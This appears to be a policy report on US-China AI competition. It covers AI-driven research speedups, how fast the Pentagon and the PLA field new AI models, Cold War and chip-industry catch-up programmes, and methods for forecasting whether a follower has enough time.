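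Tests of how good AI agents are at research seem to give conflicting results. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast in April, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In July METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best agents were better value than people only up to budgets of about $3,000, enough for an improvement of little more than 1 percent. The results probably differ because few easy improvements remained in the NanoGPT code, which people had already spent more than a year refining. The models METR tested have several successors, which may do better.

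AI progress has sped up, but not necessarily because AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which DeepSeek could also build within months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the unusually large jump to Mythos Preview. Later in 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 was speeding up its research in line with existing trends and was still well below the level of its human researchers.

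Experts draw opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, describes one camp that expects full automation and perhaps a rapid acceleration, and another that sees AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Anthropic is closer to the first camp. It argues that most progress comes from many small improvements rather than rare insights, so AI could keep speeding up research even if people still choose the direction. It considers a stall possible, for example from a shortage of chips or electricity, but unlikely.

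RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* expects countries to compete over a long period to spread AI through their economies, rather than race to a single breakthrough. If so, a follower would have more time to respond, though Sytsma's other two loops could still work against it.

The lag in months alone can't settle the question. Kokotajlo's two identical cars would also produce the pattern of 2026, a fairly steady lag with a growing gap in points. But if progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at six and a half months, the follower would be behind by more than five years of progress at today's pace.

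## How long armed forces take to turn AI models into military capability

Before a country's armed forces can use a better model, they have to buy it, approve it for secure networks, connect it to their data and software, and test it on their own tasks. They also have to train people to use it and change their doctrine, the official principles for how they fight. If this takes the leader much longer than the follower, the follower's forces can be the first to use a capability, even if the follower's developers reached it months after the leader's.

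### Who adopts a military innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that which armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they have to reorganise to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a lot of reorganisation, so few navies have them. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs very little, but older militant groups with settled methods were slow to take it up. Horowitz expects an organisation to change more easily if it is young, experiments a lot and defines its purpose broadly. A cheap but disruptive innovation can therefore favour a flexible force over a rich one.

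Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that the main obstacle is the weapons themselves, which have become too complex to copy quickly, even for a country that steals the designs. Thousands of parts affect one another, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together stays with the engineers who built them. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed 12 years later, though Gilli and Gilli doubted that it matched the F-22 even then.

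Critics can reply that a follower may not need to copy the leader's best weapon. Missiles that keep aircraft carriers at a distance cost far less than a fleet of carriers. Stealth fighters may also be a poor guide to civilian technologies. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI developed by companies for civilian customers would probably spread quickly and give the first country to use it only a short advantage.

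An open-weight model, which anyone can download, fits Horowitz's theory better, because a force gets an exact copy and doesn't have to reproduce the developer's work. The difficulties Gilli and Gilli describe return when engineers build the model into a drone or a radar system. The cost is low but not zero, because the force still needs chips. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers in May 2025 for 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. For most uses, however, reorganisation is likely to be a larger obstacle than the cost of chips.

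### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for forces to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. He also made this speed a main criterion for future purchases, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He accepted more risk in return, judging moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

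| Case | Time taken | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the 2026 strategy | 30 days | public release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, unclassified work | 8 weeks | commercial release |
| ChatGPT, unclassified work | 203 days | announcement of the plan |
| Replacing Claude on classified systems | about 90% done after six months | the ban on Claude |
| GPT-4, top-secret cloud | 14 months | public release |
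| Security approval for software | up to two years | start of the process |

Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) puts the time taken for GPT-4 at 18 months. Microsoft announced the top-secret version in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so the figure seems to include work Microsoft did before the release.

The Pentagon has improved on that but has missed its 30-day target in the cases with published dates. Its GenAI.mil platform, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, offers commercial models for sensitive but unclassified work. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro became available there in April, eight weeks after commercial customers got it. Military users had tried a preview for several weeks by then, so some may have had the model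 close to the 30-day limit. Google said it can get approval faster than its competitors because it doesn't run physically separate data centres for government customers.

ChatGPT took longer. The Pentagon announced in February that it would add it to GenAI.mil, and OpenAI expected it to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing beforehand. Users first got GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Terra (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). GPT-5.4 was then about six months old, so the Pentagon's staff started with a model about as far behind the American frontier as China's best models were.

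Classified networks are harder to change. In late April the Pentagon reached a deal with Google to use Gemini in classified settings (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). In May it signed agreements with eight companies (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*).

The Pentagon also had to remove Anthropic's Claude from these networks. It had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. About six months later, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the military's main AI system for analysing intelligence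 and finding targets, had moved months earlier. These systems already worked with one language model, which should have made it easier to connect another.

The slowest step can be the security approval that software needs before it runs on a military network. The Pentagon's AI chief said in July that approval can take up to two years, so a model may be out of date before anyone uses it, ExecutiveGov reported.

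### What happens after approval

Approval can bring in users quickly. Michael said in June that 1.5 million of the department's people were using AI, up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). But Fortune (2026) notes that most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork, so these numbers are weak evidence about combat.

Even for paperwork, access to a model isn't enough. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil couldn't connect to their inbox or other software. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that connecting a model to existing software can matter more than having a model a few months newer.

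Training and integration require people who know both the software and the job. A Pentagon task force worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build a tool that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team then relied on the officers involved to spread the tool. A single unit can change how it works this way within weeks or months, but a whole army takes much longer.

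Project Maven gives an idea of how much longer wide use takes than first use. The Pentagon started the project in April 2017 to find objects in drone videos, and analysts were using its first algorithms about eight months later. In May 2024, seven years after the project began, the Pentagon signed a $480 million contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users in several major commands. Later systems could spread faster because Maven already exists, but doctrine still has to change with them. The 2026 strategy gave commanders 30 days to name someone responsible for developing AI and fighting methods together, but it set no date for finishing that work.

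### How the Chinese military buys AI

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, including some for surprisingly sensitive systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and required delivery within three to six months of signing a contract. The PLA seems to be trying out many products to see what works. It wants software that helps commanders make decisions, for example, partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment.

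*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), an earlier study of 2,857 contract awards, also suggests that the PLA is running small trials. The 2,090 awards with known prices averaged about $256,000 and totaled $535.5 million. State-owned companies and research institutions with ties to the military still dominated the list of top suppliers, but nearly three quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. The PLA can therefore buy from the civilian companies that adapt new models fastest, although many procurement requests exclude companies less than three years old.

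DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly adoption can start. Three weeks after the model's release in January 2025, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan reported using DeepSeek at its gates, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. In March a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek, McFaul and Bresnick found. If a supplier won the contract at once and delivered the system in three to six months, the unit would have received it four to eight months after R1 came out. ChatGPT took about as long to reach GenAI.mil, though the two cases are very different.

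A military can buy an AI system before its soldiers trust it. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents that named DeepSeek over six months and some pilot projects, but also doubts among Chinese military researchers. Experts at an artillery academy considered R1 too large for small drones and warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld counted a dozen tenders that involved DeepSeek, but Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders in the Jamestown research.

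None of these documents shows how long the PLA takes to get from a trial to routine use. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether the requests had produced working systems, and had no access to classified purchases. The figure of three to six months is therefore a delivery time the PLA asks for, while the American figures mostly describe what happened.

### When the follower can be first in the field

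Suppose the leader's developers release a model today and the follower's developers match it seven months later, a typical lag for China. Each country's forces then need some time to put it into use. The follower is first in the field if

7 months + follower's fielding time < leader's fielding time.

| Leader's fielding time | Follower takes 1 month | Follower takes 1 year | Follower takes 3 years |
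|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | leader first by 7 months | leader first by 18 months | leader first by 42 months |
| 1 year | follower first by 4 months | leader first by 7 months | leader first by 31 months |
| 3 years | follower first by 28 months | follower first by 17 months | leader first by 7 months |

The Pentagon's target is one month, but GPT-4 took a little over a year to reach the top-secret cloud. Three years is plausible for a system that needs two years for security approval and another for training and changes in doctrine.

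If both armed forces take equally long to field new models, the seven-month gap between their developers becomes a seven-month gap between the forces. If the leader takes eight weeks, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the follower can't be first even if its forces adopt every new model on the day of release. If the leader takes two years, the follower can take up to 17 months without falling behind.

For a follower, reforming military procurement could therefore be a more effective single policy than helping its AI developers. Cutting the time it takes to field a model from 12 months to one gains 11 months, while completely closing the gap in models gains seven. The reform also needs no new chip factories. But the leader can make the same reform, and a force with more computing power, better sensors or better-trained officers may get more from an older model.

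### Where a few months could matter

A short lead in AI models is most likely to give a military advantage in cyber operations. The operators are specialists who already work with software, so they can adopt a new model without refitting ships or retraining whole divisions. The side that finds a software flaw first can also use it to get into a network and keep that access after the other side's models have caught up.

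Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models in hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, but the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The tests used a simulated network with no active defenders and did not penalize the models for setting off alarms, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on military networks. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so a government with unrestricted versions could exploit the gap they measured, while ordinary customers would see a smaller one.

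The gap is probably temporary. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that Britain's institute had found open-weight models moving closer to the closed frontier in cyber capability during 2026. Epoch AI later put the lag in this field at six to seven months. If American cyber forces got each new model within 30 days, they could use it for five or six months before Chinese developers had an equivalent, but if approval took a year, Chinese developers would have an equivalent first.

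The leader could also use those months defensively, to find and repair flaws in its own networks. That benefit would outlast the lead, because the flaws would stay repaired even after the follower's models became good enough to find them.

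## What past national catch-up programmes achieved

During the Cold War, several governments responded to a rival's technological lead with national programmes. The dates and results of these programmes are on record, so they can be used to check the delays and formulas worked out for AI.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that put the Soviet atomic project under a committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days later. The decree gave top priority to a project that was already under way. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had directed Soviet nuclear research since 1942, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and was already using material from spies.

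Kurchatov chose to follow the American route. By 1945 he had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Beria insisted on copying the American plutonium bomb, although Soviet scientists had a lighter design. Even so, the Soviet project took at least as long as the American one had.

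| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 49 months |
| First atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 months |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 32 months to get from a first reactor to a first bomb. Soviet engineers had a stolen bomb design but still needed plutonium. The Soviet Union brought in uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, searched for deposits at home and used prisoners to mine those it found in Central Asia. It also had to build large reactors and a chemical plant to make plutonium from the uranium.

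Holloway thinks espionage saved the Soviet bomb project months or even years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, gives the usual estimate as one to two years. If that is right, the project would have taken five or six years without spies, and espionage shortened it by a fifth to a third. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how long the project would have taken without the stolen papers, and the list of spies may still be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported on an engineer at Los Alamos whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

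The United States kept advancing. It had well over 100 atomic bombs by the time the Soviet Union tested one, and five months after that test President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet nuclear stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s. But deterring an attack doesn't require the newest bomb or the largest stockpile. A copy of a 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949, so the Soviet programme could succeed without matching the American one.

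### The American response to Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States followed 119 days later with its own satellite, Explorer 1. It could respond so quickly because it already had the rocket.

In September 1956 an Army team led by the engineer Wernher von Braun flew a Jupiter-C rocket. It was almost identical to the one that launched Explorer 1 and needed only a working fourth stage to reach orbit, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. But the government had given the satellite project to the Navy, and a visitor from Washington told von Braun to stay out of satellite work, according to NASA's *Story of Explorer 1*. The team put its rockets in storage and kept them ready.

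On the evening of Sputnik's launch, von Braun told the incoming defence secretary that the Army could put up a satellite in 60 days, which his commanding general changed to 90. On 8 November the Pentagon told the Army to prepare a launch, and Explorer 1 reached orbit 84 days later. The Army had mainly lacked permission. One of von Braun's colleagues later said the team could have beaten the Soviet Union by about half a year.

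The best-known American reforms came too late to help launch Explorer 1, the country's first satellite. The government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) a week after the launch, and NASA opened in October 1958. The National Defense Education Act became law on 2 September 1958. It paid for student loans, fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages, according to Federal Education Policy History's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*.

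Even the education act built on earlier work. According to STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of National Defense Education Act*, the Senate had passed education bills in three successive Congresses, but all had died in the House of Representatives. After Sputnik, a Senate official suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure, and it became law within 11 months of the launch. But a student who entered university in autumn 1958 and went on to a doctorate would have finished in about 1967, a decade after Sputnik.

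The United States took much longer to catch up in heavy rockets than to launch a satellite. Its Explorer 1 weighed about 14 kilograms, while the third Sputnik, launched in May 1958, weighed more than 1,300. The Soviet Union also sent the first person into space, in April 1961. The United States overtook it in lifting power only in January 1964, with the Saturn I rocket, more than six years after the first Sputnik. ARPA had funded that rocket from 1958 before handing it to NASA, and DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* traces the later Moon rocket, Saturn V, to the same programme.

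The new institutions mattered, mostly by giving more money and a clearer purpose to people already at work. Von Braun's team had begun designing a large booster in April 1957, six months before Sputnik. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff. John Glenn, the first American in orbit, flew in 1962 on an Atlas rocket, which the Air Force had been developing as a missile since the early 1950s.

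### A missile gap that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans came to believe there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union building ICBMs faster and in greater numbers than the United States. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a historical study published by the CIA, Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably by 1959.

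In 1960 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy forecast about 50, and the CIA's figure was in between. All these forecasts were too high. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, in a paper reprinted as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The head of Air Force intelligence still disagreed and put the number at about 50.

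Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's boasts and American interests had all misled the forecasters. Bird and Bird note that the highest estimates came from the service most likely to gain from an exaggerated threat. Opponents of President Eisenhower also used leaked estimates against him.

The forecasters had also assumed that a successful test would soon lead to mass deployment. The first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile they deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. These missiles were a real threat, but the American forecasts had focused on ICBMs.

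The United States started or accelerated about a dozen missile and bomber programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. It was already ahead or soon would be, so these programmes widened its lead. The country took longer to measure Soviet forces accurately than it had to launch its first satellite. Eisenhower approved a reconnaissance satellite programme in February 1958, but the first fully successful flight came in August 1960, and the intelligence agencies corrected their estimate of Soviet missiles 13 months later. A government can therefore spend years trying to close a gap before it knows whether the gap exists.

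### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet computers were incompatible with one another, so users had to write much of their own software. The Soviet Union built about 1,300 computers in 1972, compared with more than 20,000 in the United States, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

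Soviet officials were slow to settle on copying IBM's System/360 in a series of computers called Ryad. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior Soviet academician revealed the plan in about 1964, at least five years before it became official in December 1969 through an agreement between the Soviet Union and its East European allies. Six months later, IBM announced System/360's successor, System/370. The first Ryad models went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM's originals.

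By copying an IBM design, the Soviet Union avoided the risk of a failed design of its own and hoped to use IBM's large library of programs. It also secretly acquired some of the embargoed machines. But a computer of this type needed integrated circuits, multilayer circuit boards and magnetic discs. In 1967 Soviet industry wasn't producing the circuits or boards in series and had barely begun work on the discs. The CIA pointed out that having a machine to inspect did not make it any easier to move from the laboratory to mass production.

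A Soviet planning official had promised 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers between 1971 and 1975, but the CIA expected the factories to make only a few hundred in 1975. One mid-sized Ryad cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, five times as much as its IBM counterpart. The smallest Soviet-built model cost nearly twice as much as an older Soviet computer with about the same power, so many users had little reason to switch.

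The CIA's later estimates suggest that the lag then grew. *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put it at about seven years in the mid-1970s. The report forecast that by the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. These are the judgments of a rival's intelligence agency, and the second is only a forecast. In Gan's model, a follower that relies on copying settles at a fixed distance behind a steady leader, but Soviet industry was apparently falling further behind.

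Before 1969, the Soviet Union and East Germany each tried to build a computer using IBM's design and failed because their components were inadequate. An original Soviet design would also have needed better components, so the decision to copy may be less to blame than it seems. But copying had a lasting drawback, because Soviet designers had to stay compatible with IBM to keep their programs working and so had to wait for its next machine.

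Results also varied within the programme. The CIA reported that an East German Ryad ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, while Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on a smaller model. It also found that public and confidential technical documents had helped the designers more than captured hardware had.

### Japan's chip project and SEMATECH

Japan's chip project grew out of a fear of falling behind IBM that turned out to be exaggerated. In 1974 Japanese officials and companies learned that IBM was planning a new generation of computers called Future System. Okuyama, the head of a Japanese chip company, recalls that they expected IBM to have million-bit memory chips by 1980, while Japan, at its usual pace, would not have them until 1988. IBM cancelled Future System in 1975, but the Japanese government still started its project in 1976. The project was called VLSI,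 for "very large-scale integration", which means packing many more components onto a chip.

Japan's VLSI project ran from 1976 to 1980. Researchers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked in a shared laboratory on methods that every company would need, such as printing finer circuits. Outside the laboratory, the companies competed on products. The project cost 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

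By the early 1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's newest memory chips. METI reports that Japan's share of the whole chip market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. METI, which succeeded the ministry that ran the project, attributes this to the project, but market share figures alone can't show what caused the rise. The five companies were already experienced chipmakers with large customers at home. METI estimates that government subsidies around that time came to no more than 0.5 percent of their sales.

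Japan's later experience also suggests that the project only partly explains the country's earlier success. When the industry slumped in the 1990s, the government tried to repeat that success with many new research projects (Fujimura 2009, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*), but Japan's market share kept falling.

The United States had by then fallen behind in memory chips, and it responded with a similar organisation. In 1987, 14 American companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve manufacturing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid nearly half. American companies regained the largest share of the world market in 1993.

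Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered it exceedingly difficult to test whether SEMATECH had caused the recovery. They asked instead how membership affected a company's own research spending. Each member contributed about 1 percent of its chip sales. If the 14 members were equal in size and the government doubled their money, the consortium's research would be worth 28 percent of one member's sales. If a fraction θ of that work replaced research a member would otherwise have done, its total research spending would fall by

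28θ − 1 percent of sales.

Membership would then save a company money if at least one twenty-eighth of the consortium's research was useful to it in this way. From data on 71 companies, including six members, Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH cut its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that it mainly reduced duplicated work, and argued that companies would have had reason to do this without a subsidy.

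Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found substantial errors in the earlier study. In some of their calculations, members cut research spending by about 2 percent of sales, which would make θ about 0.11 in the formula. But adding more companies and years made the estimates less precise, and the results varied by method. Flamm and Wang also rejected the argument against subsidies, because in economic theory even companies that agree to pay for research that benefits everyone may end up spending less.

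They were certain only that many members found SEMATECH worth paying for. After the subsidy ended in 1996, members contributed more than they had before. This is good evidence that the research was useful, but only weakly suggests that it caused the American chip industry's recovery. American companies had also moved from memory chips to processors, the yen had risen sharply, a 1986 trade agreement had restricted cheap Japanese exports, and South Korean companies were taking over much of Japan's memory business.

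### When the leader tries to keep its technology at home

Britain led the world in textile machinery in the late eighteenth century and tried to keep its lead by law. Parliament had restricted the emigration of skilled workers since 1719, and in 1774 it banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen. It lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the ban on machinery in 1843.

Britain's laws against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines did not stop Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. Slater sailed to the United States in 1789 and by the end of 1790 had similar machines running in Rhode Island, built from memory with the help of local craftsmen. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill 19 years earlier, in 1771, but Slater needed little more than a year to reproduce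 the machines. The historian David Jeremy's 1977 article *Damming the Flood* found that the laws failed to prevent the outflow of workers and machines. Jeremy argued in a later book that the workers mattered more.

The ban may still have slowed countries with fewer mechanics of their own. In a 1989 study of Norway, the historian Kristine Bruland described how mills there grew quickly after the 1840s by buying complete sets of British machinery, often with British workers to set it up. That would have been much harder while the ban was in force.

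During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in 1968 that the embargo had done little to slow Soviet economic or military growth. Michael Mastanduno found in *Economic Containment* (1992) that the allies cooperated better on a narrow list of military technologies than on a broad effort to weaken the Soviet economy.

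The Ryad programme gives some support to both views. The CIA found in 1973 that the Soviet Union had acquired much Western equipment for making integrated circuits despite the embargo, some of it from the United States, France, Britain and Japan. Yet it was still trying to buy complete automated factories for circuits and discs, which suggests that it couldn't easily obtain everything it needed for mass production. Soviet industry also suffered from poor coordination and bad quality control, so the embargo's effect is hard to isolate, as is the effect of today's chip controls.

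One illegal sale can matter if it supplies what the follower lacks most. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, with Norwegian control systems, that could make quieter submarine propellers. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Others replied that the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

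### Comparing the cases

| Programme | Goal | Main obstacles | Capacity at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | fixed | several, above all uranium and plutonium | strong physics, a small project and spies | first bomb four years after the decree |
| First American satellite | fixed | one, permission | a tested rocket | 119 days after Sputnik |
| American heavy rockets | moving | several | missile programmes and experienced engineers | ahead after more than six years |
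| Soviet copy of IBM | moving | many, from circuits to software | weak electronics industry | lag of about seven years, expected to grow |
| Japan's VLSI project | moving | mainly manufacturing methods | five experienced chipmakers | ahead in memory chips after about five years |
| SEMATECH | moving | manufacturing methods and equipment | the former world leader | largest market share after six years, cause disputed |

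The fastest result came from a single decision that removed the only important obstacle. The worst came from a programme that had a good design but few of the parts needed to build it, while the leader kept advancing. The followers that overtook an advancing leader already had strong companies or engineering teams, and new money or coordination helped these do more.

Whether a catch-up goal is fixed or moving depends partly on what the government wants. The Soviet Union took four years to get a bomb and about three decades to match the American stockpile. In AI, a government could aim for a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to find flaws in the government's own networks, or for parity with the leading models, which improve every few months. The bomb and the first satellite are reasonable precedents for reaching a fixed capability but poor ones for reaching parity.

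These cases can't establish a rule. The Ryad programme faced a moving goal, many obstacles and a weak industry all at once, so its outcome doesn't show which of them did the most harm. The Soviet attempt to land people on the Moon had a fixed goal and a strong rocket industry and still failed. Its N1 rocket was lost on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972.

People also remember successful programmes better than failed ones. In 1966 France launched the Plan Calcul to build a national computer industry that could compete with IBM, but the company it created never came close to competing and merged with a partly American-owned rival ten years later. If 20 countries launch such programmes and five catch up, a study of only those five will find that each had a programme, even if the programmes made no difference.

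## How analysts judge whether there is enough time

A government has to choose a policy before it knows how long the policy will take or how much time is left. Analysts estimate both by extending trends, comparing the case with earlier ones, building formal models, asking experts or writing scenarios.

### What each method can miss

Extending a trend is the simplest method, but the result depends on where the trend starts. Brookings notes that nobody measured the American lead in months when President Trump visited Beijing in 2017. If both countries keep their current rates for another decade, it expects the United States to be the one trying to prove itself a peer in 2036. The trend since 2017 shows China closing in fast, but over the past two years its AI lag has gone up and down with no clear direction. Analysts also can't use a trend to predict a new kind of model or a new export rule.

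A reference class depends just as heavily on the choice of past cases. Forecasts of Chinese EUV machines rely on a single case, ASML. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied more than ten technologies that spread across whole economies, such as electricity, and found that the spread took decades. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding suggests that AI may likewise need ten years or more to affect national power. Unlike electricity, however, AI now does part of the research that improves it. Ding grants that this might make AI spread faster, but replies that organisations still have to change how they work. For a while, even a three-engineer team at OpenAI that built a product entirely with AI-written code spent every Friday cleaning up poor work.

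To build a formal model, analysts have to state their assumptions, and they can then test which ones matter. In Gan's model, for example, two governments could sustain a pause for 18.9 months. This rises only to 19.1 months if AI takes twice as long to get from automating programming to surpassing human experts. It rises to 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but if they cost twice as much, the governments can't sustain a pause at all. On these assumptions, a government would gain more from a good estimate of inspection costs than from a better forecast of AI progress. But analysts can't use a model to test the importance of factors it leaves out. Neither Gan's model nor Sytsma's includes a follower that turns down chips it is allowed to buy, as Beijing did with most of the H200s.

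Experts can take account of things that no data set contains, such as how well a factory is running, but their judgments are often hard to check. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American security intelligence company Recorded Future, relies on phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly", which readers interpret differently. Numerical probabilities are easier to score. A common score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 20 percent chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 80 percent scores 0.64. Analysts need many such forecasts to tell skill from luck.

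Scenarios help officials think through how one event might lead to another, but their detail makes them seem more probable than they are. Every step has to come true, so a scenario with five independent steps, each 80 percent likely, has only a 33 percent chance of happening as written. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures, one in which American controls secure a large lead and one in which weak controls let China draw close. Ding objects that other futures are more likely, such as one in which Washington tightens its controls and Chinese developers keep up anyway.

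### Imported chips or a national chip programme

A follower could import AI chips if the leader allows it, or its government could start a programme to make them. The table gives low and high times for each stage, in months.

| Stage | Imports, low | Imports, high | Programme, low | Programme, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem and deciding | 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Rules and licences, or funding | 2 | 5 | 3 | 27 |
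| Delivering chips, or building a factory | 1 | 6 | 22 | 78 |
| Getting production to work | | | 5 | 24 |
| Installing the chips | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Training a better model | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Sum | 9 | 45 | 36 | 163 |
| Saved by overlap | 2 | 6 | 5 | 33 |
| Total | 7 | 39 | 31 | 130 |

Many of these times come from recent cases, such as the 18 months between the US government's warning about rented chips and its rule, the five months to clear buyers of the H200, and the 27 months from the CHIPS Act to TSMC's award. The factory times range from 22 months, the Chinese average, to 78 months, the top of Sytsma's range. Production can be slow to improve. Recorded Future reported that 40 percent of the AI chips Huawei produced were usable, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The remaining figures, including the low estimates for decisions and licences, are assumptions.

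Researchers can prepare on older chips while they wait for new ones, and analysts assume this halves the training time. Builders can also start before the subsidy arrives, as TSMC did in Arizona, so funding adds no time to the programme.

| Window | Permission to import | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | too slow | too slow |
| 24 months | in time in about 56% of cases | too slow |
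| 10 years | in time | in time in nearly all cases, if the factory can get its machines |

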